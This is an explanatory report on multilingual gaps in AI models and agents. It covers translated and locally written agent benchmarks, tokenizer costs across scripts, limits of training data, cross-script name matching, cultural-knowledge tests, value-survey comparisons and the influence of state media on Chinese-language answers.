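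The translated text also has to match the software around it. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted into Japanese a customer-service test in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They replaced American names, airports and prices with Japanese ones, and experts reviewed the result. For comparison, they also made a version with the largely automatic method of *SEATauBench* (2026), a similar test for Southeast Asian languages. In the shop tasks, errors in the automatic version caused 54 of one model's 342 attempts to fail and 56 of another's, compared with 4 and 6 in the carefully adapted version. Most of these errors arose because the instructions for using the shop's software were in Japanese but the software still expected English.

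The English original was also flawed because it left out attempts that kept ending in a blank or garbled reply. A model could therefore raise its score by failing to answer, and a cross-lingual gap based on that score would have been meaningless. When Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on the English airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

On tasks that were the same in both languages apart from the adaptation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.8 points lower in Japanese on the airline tasks, but 2.9 points higher on the shop tasks and 5.8 points higher on the phone company tasks. So in a carefully adapted test, at least one leading model can score either lower or higher in Japanese.

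### Do larger models close the gap?

Caciolai and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen-3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some versions use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the 35-billion-parameter version does less computation than the 27-billion one. The scores are for a single attempt.

| Size in billions (used per token) | English | Ten other languages | Gap | Other languages as a share of English |
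|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (3) | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 55% |
| 122 (10) | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27 (27) | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 (17) | 31.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 60% |

The gap grew from 8.1 points for the 35-billion-parameter version, which does the least computation, to 12.7 for the largest. But scores outside English nearly doubled, and they rose slightly as a share of the English score. The largest version beat the 35-billion one in every language, with the biggest gain in English. Larger versions didn't always do better, though. The 27-billion version beat the 122-billion one in every language and had the best Japanese score of the four, at 12.5% against 10.0% for the largest.

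The model scored highest in English at every size, although its developer is Chinese. The largest version scored 16.2% in Mandarin, about half its English score and lower than its scores in Turkish and Indonesian. Translation defects in the test may explain part of that low score, since they accounted for 45% of Claude's failures in Mandarin.

Yano and colleagues also tested the 27-billion-parameter and 397-billion-parameter versions, and the larger one had a wider gap between English and Japanese on some tasks and a narrower gap on others. In the Meta test, the gap grew from 15.0 points for the smaller version to 21.6 for the larger. In the Japanese customer-service test, it shrank from 14.6 to 7.1 points for the shop and from 7.6 to 2.3 for the phone company, but grew from zero to 9.8 for the airline.

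The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. The largest version solved 98.5% of the phone-company tasks in English, so its English score could barely rise further, while its Japanese score could still catch up. It solved less than a third of the Meta tasks in English, so its English score could still rise a lot and widen the gap. A larger model may therefore close the gap on routine work but widen it on harder work.

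### Tasks written for each language

Translating a test lets researchers change one thing at a time while keeping the task the same. For example, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) varies the customer's language separately from the language of the agent's instructions. But a translated task may not be something anyone in the other country would ask for. One of Kim and colleagues' tasks involved returning bottles on an American road trip, with distances in miles. The machine-translated Korean version kept the American highways, and the linguists had to substitute Korean roads and a Korean recycling scheme.

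In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation by creating 1,600 office tasks separately for the United States, the United Kingdom and six other settings, each with its own language. People wrote the starting ideas, software expanded them into full tasks, and reviewers who knew the language and culture checked the results. An agent passes only if it completes the task without altering any unrelated files.

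| Model | US English | Spanish | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.4 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 47.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.5 |

Mistranslation can't explain these gaps, so they are good evidence that agents have real difficulty outside English. Their exact size is less informative, because the Chinese tasks may be harder than the American ones. Comparing models partly avoids this problem, since they were all given the same Chinese tasks. Qwen scored 12.5 points lower in Chinese than in US English, while Gemini scored 19.8 points lower. Qwen's Chinese training probably helped, but Chinese was still its weakest language.

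### Newer agents and smaller languages

Tests from September and October 2026 extend the evidence to newer models and to languages with less text online. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. Success on a single attempt was 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in the low-resource group, which includes Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Telugu, than in the high-resource group, which includes English. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 51.3% to 44.8%. Its rate of solving a task three times out of three fell by fewer points, from 34.3% to 29.6%. In the Meta study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7's reliability fell more than its single-attempt success.

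Some of this drop may also come from translation. Human experts rated the translations for high-resource languages at 4.28 out of 5, and a model judge rated those for low-resource languages at 3.91. Because the raters differed, the true difference in quality could be larger or smaller.

Newer models don't always have smaller gaps. *LoWAgent* (2026) compares agents that operate websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Compared with English, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost between 1.5 points in Hindi and 7.3 in Amharic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna lost between 8.9 and 15.6 points, more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna did in every language except Amharic.

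Success rates also don't show how much work an agent did to complete a task. In Kuang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the shop's search tool looks for products whose descriptions share words with the query. Between 6% and 17% of searches found nothing in English, compared with 54% to 69% in low-resource languages. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max had to put four products in a basket. It succeeded in both English and Telugu, but took 25 steps in English and 201 in Telugu, where it began by searching a Telugu catalogue with English phrases.

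## Why do models do worse in some languages and scripts?

The main reason is probably the training text. Most languages have far less of it than English, and it often contains less of what tests and users ask about. Tokenizers also split text in some languages into many more pieces, which makes answers slower and more expensive and can make them worse. Small models lack the capacity to cover many languages well, and even large ones can fail to match a name written in two scripts.

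### Running out of text

Models tend to score higher in languages with more text online, but that doesn't prove that the amount of text is the cause. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence from 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained models on one language at a time, performance in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili improved at similar rates as the models and the amount of text grew. Performance in Hindi and Swahili fell behind only when there was no new text left and training had to repeat old text.

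Repeated text is worth less each time. If U is the amount of unique text and D is the total used in training, counting repeats, Longpre and colleagues estimate its value as

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. However many times the text is repeated, the result can't exceed U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, the 0.89 billion words of Telugu in *FineWeb2* could never be worth more than about 2.7 billion, less than a tenth of the collection's Czech text.

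### How text becomes tokens

A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. Most current tokenizers build this list by *byte-pair encoding*. A byte is a small unit of computer storage with 256 possible values, and every character in every script can be written as one or more bytes. The method has four steps:

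1. Start with the 256 bytes as the vocabulary.
2. Take a large sample of text and count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary is full, often at between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice. The pair *h* and *e* occurs 11 times, so the first merge makes *he* a token. The most frequent pair is now *t* and *he*, which occurs nine times, so the second merge makes *the*. The third merge joins *the* and *n*, which occur together three times, into *then*. If the sample also contains the Telugu word for water, నీరు, once, that word starts as 12 bytes, and no pair of adjacent bytes in it occurs more than twice. If the vocabulary is full after three merges, "then" takes one token and నీరు still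 takes 12.

Some scripts are also at a disadvantage because they take more bytes to encode. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, while a Devanagari or Telugu character takes three, and vowel signs count as separate characters. The table shows one short sentence in three languages.

| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The water is cold | पानी ठंडा है | నీరు చల్లగా ఉంది |
| Characters, including spaces | 17 | 12 | 16 |
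| Tokens with no merges (one per byte) | 17 | 32 | 44 |
| Tokens if the vocabulary has every word | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The Telugu sentence takes more than twice as many tokens as the English one with no merges, but it would take fewer than the English one if the vocabulary included every word. Real tokenizers fall somewhere in between, depending largely on how much of each language was in the sample. The sample doesn't explain all of the difference, since *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found unequal token counts even among tokenizers that each covered a single language and had comparable training.

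### What the extra tokens cost

In 2023, researchers found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the difference considerably. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences in Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens each language needs for every English token. Sarvam is an Indian developer.

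| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4 | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 8.32 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 1.46 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

An average Telugu sentence took about 219 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and takes about 51 with GPT-4o's, compared with about 26 for an English sentence with either. OpenAI has made no such improvement for Santali. These counts come from Arimbur and colleagues, who work for a company that has developed a competing tokenizer, but they published their code and counts. They couldn't include Claude or Gemini, whose tokenizers aren't public.

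Other measurements also show a large improvement. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), Gubler found that Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer averages 9.3 bytes of Hindi per token, or about three characters. GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, averages 1.7 bytes, or a little over half a character. The gain for English was less than 10%.

A language written in the Latin alphabet can still need many tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Mizo, a language of northeast India that uses Latin letters, needs more tokens than Bengali. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba, which is written in Latin letters with added marks, had the highest count on that tokenizer. Typing an Indian language in Latin letters used to reduce the number of tokens. For Hindi, it cut the number by 60% with GPT-4's tokenizer, but it adds 8% with GPT-4o's.

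Developers usually charge by the token, so text that is split into more tokens costs more to process. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-4o and handling 100,000 conversations a month would cost the equivalent of about $600 in English, $940 in Hindi, $1,160 in Telugu and $3,000 in Odia. The estimate assumes that everything the model processes is in the customer's language. Real chatbots often have long instructions in English, which would narrow the difference. The choice of model affects the cost more than the language does. At November 2026 prices, the same service would cost less in Telugu on Sarvam-105B than in English on GPT-5 mini.

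Extra tokens also take time, because a model writes one token after another. At the same number of tokens per second, an answer in Telugu takes almost twice as long as one in English. Extra tokens also take up space in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a window that holds 100 pages of English holds about 52 pages of Telugu or 20 of Odia.

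An agent can run out of context window partway through a task. In the Meta study of agents on a simulated phone, Caciolai and colleagues gave the open-weight models a window of 131,000 tokens. Up to 44% of runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Mandarin filled the window and were cut short. Higher token counts are a likely cause, although an agent that takes more steps also fills its window sooner. The researchers gave a larger window to runs that had failed only for this reason, so the cut-offs don't explain the gaps they reported. A user who couldn't enlarge the window would have had an unfinished task.

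### Separating the text from the tokenizer

Languages with little training text usually also have high token counts, so it is hard to tell which causes more mistakes. One way to find out is to change one and keep the other the same. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* with small models trained from scratch in English and Spanish. In their first comparison, the models differed both in their training text and in how well the tokenizer suited the language, which they say made the gap between the models hard to attribute. They then gave the Spanish model a tokenizer made for Spanish, and finally replaced its Spanish web text with a translation of the English model's training text.

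| Model (1 billion parameters) | Sentence completion | School science | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, general tokenizer, Spanish web text | 52.7 | 53.3 | 3.8 |
| Spanish, Spanish tokenizer, Spanish web text | 56.6 | 55.8 | 4.7 |
| Spanish, Spanish tokenizer, translated English text | 56.3 | 60.7 | 21.3 |
| English, English tokenizer, original English text | 58.6 | 66.6 | 28.3 |

The new tokenizer helped most with completing sentences, adding 3.9 points. The new text made no real difference there but added almost 5 points in science and 17 in trivia. So the tokenizer mattered more for handling the language, and the text mattered more for knowing facts.

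Both results have other possible explanations. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but the Spanish tokenizer fits about 5.1 characters of Spanish into each token, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 for the general tokenizer. The model with the Spanish tokenizer therefore learned from at least a third more text, which may account for some of its improvement. The tests were also translated from English, so training on translated English text probably exposed the Spanish model to more of the facts they cover. The original web text might have been better for questions about Spanish local politics.

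Some of the remaining gap came from the wording of the answers. Janeiro and colleagues trained another English model on English text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points lower in science than the ordinary English model, although both learned from the same documents. When the researchers accepted several phrasings of each answer, this difference almost disappeared, and the gap between English and Spanish fell to half a point or less on the multiple-choice tests. A gap of about 4 points remained in trivia.

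Spanish is a large language in Latin script, and the balance could be different for Telugu. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 54 different tokenizers on the same collection of text, then measured how well each model predicted new text in 31 languages and 11 writing systems. The tokenizer made a measurable difference in every language, and the difference tended to be larger in languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.52). For all 31 languages, predictions were worse when the language was left out of the sample of text used to build the tokenizer.

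A better tokenizer can't make up for missing training text, at least in models with 1.27 billion parameters. Meister and colleagues tried to give scarce languages more of the vocabulary by giving those with the least training text the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample. Predictions got worse on average, and most of all in Tamil, which had received the largest share. The error in Tamil rose by 0.267 bits per byte, more than four times the typical variation between ordinary tokenizers in any language. The researchers suspect that the training text contained too few examples of the new Tamil tokens for the model to learn how to use them. When they repeated the experiment with enough text to avoid repetition, the error in Tamil rose about half as much.

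A low token count isn't always an advantage. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, using altered text such as Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where *ş* becomes *s*. Typing errors and similar noise harmed performance more in other languages than in English. One of the most robust models used single bytes as tokens, the method that needs the most tokens for a given text. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so this one was trained on only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

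### Sharing one model among many languages

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each language it covers needs some of them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the *curse of multilinguality*. Longpre and colleagues measured it by fitting this formula to their training runs:

error = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 is positive because languages share the model's limited capacity, and −0.04 is negative because training on one language also improves results in others. With four times as many languages, the middle term grows by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the last term shrinks by about 5%. To keep quality the same in every language, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in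 total, which is 32% less text per language.

By this estimate, competition for space is a mild problem that a somewhat larger model can solve. But the formula assumes that every language contributes the same amount of text without repetition, which isn't possible for a language like Santali.

Other experiments also found that languages compete with one another in small models. The models in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) process text as images and have no tokenizer, so their languages can't be competing for places in a vocabulary. Adding languages still lowered scores in the original four, even when the amount of text per language was held constant, but a larger model more than made up the loss. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models on rewriting informal text in standard spelling. Performance fell by about 40% from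 its peak when one fixed-size model covered 12 languages.

Larger models seem to lose less when languages are added. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) expanded a 3-billion-parameter model from 25 languages to 400, and the model's English hardly got worse. Competition between languages for a model's capacity may therefore explain some of the poor results of small models in Lao or Ilocano, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap in the largest models.

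Training on one language can also help or hurt a model's performance in another. Longpre and colleagues scored this effect for pairs of languages, with zero meaning no effect and negative scores meaning harm. The average harm was smaller for pairs that shared a script (−0.23) than for pairs that didn't (−0.39). Languages with the same script can share tokens, so what a model learns about a word in Spanish may carry over to a similar word in Catalan.

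### Reasoning through English

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that five open-weight models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. The main exception was that some reasoned in Chinese when asked in Chinese. A model that reasons in English has to interpret the question in English and then express its conclusion in the original language, and it can make a mistake at either step. But reasoning in English isn't necessarily a disadvantage, as the Southeast Asian tests showed.

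It is less clear whether models also use English internally when they don't write out any reasoning. Some researchers suggest that models in effect translate a question into English, work out the answer and translate it back. If so, English should be their best language, but it wasn't in the comprehension test by Moskvina and colleagues. A language's similarity to Spanish predicted accuracy better than its similarity to English did, and GPT-4o did slightly better in languages further from English.

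The internal default may have more to do with script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) identified small groups of components that control whether a model writes in a non-Latin script. Components found using Hindi or Arabic also worked for most of the other languages the researchers tried, which included Russian, Greek and Japanese. Writing in Latin script didn't depend on any such small group. This suggests that the models write in Latin script by default, but it doesn't show that they translate through English.

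### Names that don't match

Script has a clearer effect when a model needs a fact that it learned in another language. Bandarkar and colleagues tested models on questions about local knowledge, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery, where the answer probably appears in only one or a few languages in the training text. After allowing for the model, the source of the question and how well the model could read the language, they found that models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the source. Once they also allowed for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were related, or even the same.

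One reason is that names change between scripts. A Serbian name can have several plausible spellings in English, and a model may not connect any of them with the Cyrillic original. Supplying the key name in its original language raised accuracy on one of the tests by an average of 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the rest. Across the three models reported, this reduced the average gap between the two groups of questions from 6.5 points to 5.0. Names therefore explain part of the gap, but most of it remains. Unclear translations may explain some of the rest, since rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

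The problem can also arise within one language. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models could tell that two versions of a Marathi name referred to the same person. For 154 pairs that looked similar in Latin letters, accuracy was 32.1% when both names were in Latin letters and 10.8% when both were in Devanagari. The language and the people were the same, so the difference must come from how the model handles the script. The test can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of how much Devanagari text was in the training data. Caciolai and colleagues saw related mistakes in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi, where agents using a phone's apps didn't always consider the different forms a name could take.

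Leading models may have largely overcome the barrier between scripts in some tasks. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) tested models that process both images and text in Punjabi, which is written in more than one script. The strongest models did about as well when the worked examples and the question were in different scripts as when they were in the same one. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's performance fell by about a third in one of the mixed-script combinations.

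### Little text and an unfamiliar script

A language with few speakers and a non-Latin script may do worse than either disadvantage alone would predict. In February 2026, Moskvina and colleagues reported that the number of speakers mattered much more for languages in non-Latin scripts than for those in Latin script. For GPT-4o, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of speakers was associated with at least 80% higher odds of a correct answer in non-Latin scripts, but only 5% higher odds in Latin script. The effect was also much stronger in non-Latin scripts for Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers concluded that languages in these scripts need considerably more training text to reach the same accuracy.

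Their data don't fully support that conclusion. They measured the number of speakers, not the amount of text, and only five of their 12 languages use a non-Latin script. Greek and Japanese, where all three models did worst, have the fewest speakers of those five, so the result depends heavily on two languages. Japanese also has plenty of text online, and Greek had one of the smallest gaps in *PluraMath*.

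In the larger tokenizer study, Meister and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of script from that of the amount of training text, because the two were too closely linked in their 31 languages.

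## Can a model be fluent in a language and still misread its culture?

Yes. A model can write grammatical Igbo and still be wrong about what a kola nut means at an Igbo family gathering. Almost any text in a language helps a model learn its grammar, but a local custom or institution may appear in few documents or none. Researchers test cultural knowledge by asking models questions that local people have written, by having local readers mark the errors in longer answers, and by comparing models' answers with national opinion surveys. The first two methods have exposed clear gaps, but the survey results are harder to interpret.

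### Choosing the right answer and explaining it

Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 296 questions about kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. The questions came from community sources, and native speakers checked them all. The models answered every question in multiple-choice form, in both English and Igbo. They also answered 59 of the questions in their own words, and a linguist who is a native speaker scored these answers.

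On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. GPT-4o mini's language was nearly perfect, and its scores didn't differ significantly between English and Igbo. For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy was about as low in English as in Igbo, so the language of the question wasn't the main obstacle. Gemini's accuracy score was higher in Igbo (0.78 out of 2) than in English (0.24). The two smallest models failed at the language itself, and their output was often incoherent or repetitive.

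The multiple-choice questions were probably too easy. Llama-3.3-70B got 99.0% of them right in English, and some of the wrong options were implausible. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family, one wrong option was to give each person a strictly equal share in the name of egalitarianism. The scores for explanations may be too low, since they depend on one person's judgement. Uzor and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of 2026, which may do better.

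### Exam questions about the United States

Developers' multilingual scores are weak evidence of local knowledge, because many of the test questions are about the United States. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) reports a review by 200 people of 2,850 questions from the English exam that the Global-MMLU test is based on, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. The study found that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the questions tied to a single culture, and African culture for 1.1%. North America or Europe accounted for 84.9% of the questions tied to a single region.

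The paper's list of findings describes the whole 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, which slightly overstates the result. The share varies by subject, from about 3% in science, technology and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. One set of ethics questions is explicitly about moral standards in the US. A model that does well on Global-MMLU in Yoruba can therefore answer questions about American history in Yoruba, but the test contains very little about Nigeria.

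Newer tests start from local knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 Indian experts wrote the questions and the marking criteria for each one, and a model grades answers against those criteria. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. This filtering leaves room to measure progress, but it makes the test unusually hard, so a low score doesn't show how often a model misleads ordinary users in India. The filtering may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors.

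*Global PIQA* (2025) covers far more languages, with questions about everyday life that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand in 141 language varieties. More than half of its locally written questions mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. Writing by hand avoids the culturally misplaced questions that shared templates can produce. Uzor and colleagues point out that an earlier test, BLEnD, includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

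### Missing knowledge or weak language skills?

A wrong answer about Telugu culture, given in Telugu, could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it reads Telugu badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language, and calculated

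local-language advantage = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

The second bracket measures how much worse a model handles the language in general. Subtracting it leaves the part specific to local culture. The table gives averages for groups of languages, ordered from those with the least digital text to those with the most.

| Languages | Local − English, general questions | Local − English, cultural questions | Local-language advantage |
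|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Farsi, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The gaps are in log-odds, which account for some questions being harder than others. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a general question in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers its chance in Telugu or Nepali to 23%. On a cultural question, a gap of −0.27 lowers the same 50% chance only to 43%. The smaller drop on questions about the local culture suggests that models learned some of that knowledge through the local language. Models still did better in English than in most of these languages, but on cultural questions they did better in Chinese and French than in English.

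Translation may account for part of this advantage. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural ones from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones, and both effects increase the calculated advantage. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers reject poor English translations, which reduces the problem but can't remove it when a local term has no English equivalent.

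### What local readers notice

People also ask chatbots for stories, ideas and advice, where no single answer is correct. *JuICE* (2026) collected 1,050 such answers, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, two of whom read each answer and marked anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. Two model judges did the same. An error counted only if the human readers agreed on it.

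Some errors were simple mistakes of fact or grammar, but others were subtler. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though people there associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

| Country and language | Errors per answer | Subtle errors per answer |
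|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| South Korea, English | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| South Korea, Korean | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Indonesia, English | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Bangladesh, English | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 11.6 | 4.1 |

Subtle errors were no more common in English answers about Bangladesh than in those about the United States. Each country had its own readers, who may have been more or less strict, so this doesn't prove that the models know both countries equally well. Comparing two languages within one country is more reliable. In all three Asian countries, readers found more subtle errors in the local language than in English, and almost twice as many in Bangladesh. Subtle errors include mistakes of tone and politeness, so some of the difference comes from language rather than knowledge of the culture. Still, asking in Bengali didn't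 produce answers that seemed more natural to Bangladeshi readers.

Model judges are poor substitutes for these readers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and fewer than half of the passages it marked were confirmed errors. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with the linguist about language quality but hardly at all about cultural accuracy, which it rated too highly. A developer who relies on a model judge could therefore accept an answer that a local reader would find odd.

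### Comparing models with national surveys

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. In 2023 and 2024, researchers began giving its questions to chatbots. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known example in which five GPT models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to those of that country's population in 71% to 81% of cases.

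Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models, using 101 questions and 13 countries, including Egypt, India, Kenya, Mexico and China. For each question, they measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers people gave, from 0 (identical) to 1. They checked whether different prompts reduced that distance, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Positive numbers in the table mean the model's answers moved closer to those of the local population.

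| Model | Asked in the local language | Also told the user's country | Asked to answer as a local | Asked to predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language barely affected the match, and made it slightly worse for three of the four models. Asking for a prediction usually worked best, which suggests that models encode more about local opinion than their own answers reflect. But the improvements were small compared with the starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37.

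Those distances look worse than they are, because they compare a model's single answer with the spread of answers in a population. If 62% of people answer yes to a question and 38% answer no, a model that answers yes is at a distance of 0.38, the lowest possible for a single answer.

The new results fit the older finding of a Western default, but only indirectly. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict public opinion helped least in Great Britain, Canada and the United States, probably because its ordinary answers were already fairly close to public opinion there. It helped most on questions about religion. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and failed to predict the high trust people report in China.

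Models built for a region didn't do better. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked Jais, an Arabic-focused model, to predict answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, its predictions were slightly further from local opinion than its ordinary English answers. GPT-5.4's predictions were closer by 0.114.

### Political answers in Chinese and English

More text in a language can also bring distortions. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one of them from the training data to the models' answers. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions,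 the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

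Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. When a model did the judging, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

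The difference persists in newer models. *Model Audit*, an online companion to the paper, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all nine were more favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap on questions about China because its English answers were strongly pro-China too. A small gap between languages therefore does not rule out a slant in both.

Waight and colleagues also looked beyond China, studying 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models were to its government in the local language compared with English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, the researchers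 say they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models. Their comparisons measure how favourable an answer is, not whether the Chinese or the English version is more accurate.

### Whose culture, and should a model match it?

A national average can hide disagreement within a country. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) therefore analyses ethnically diverse countries separately from more uniform ones, although people also differ by age, religion and class. Even a test of one ethnic group can miss local variation. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as people from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so the test couldn't show whether the models could distinguish between them.

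*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research that found the World Values Survey's value scales aren't reliably comparable across countries outside wealthy democracies. Part of the gap between a model's answers and Jordanians' answers may therefore come from Jordanians understanding a question differently than people in other countries do.

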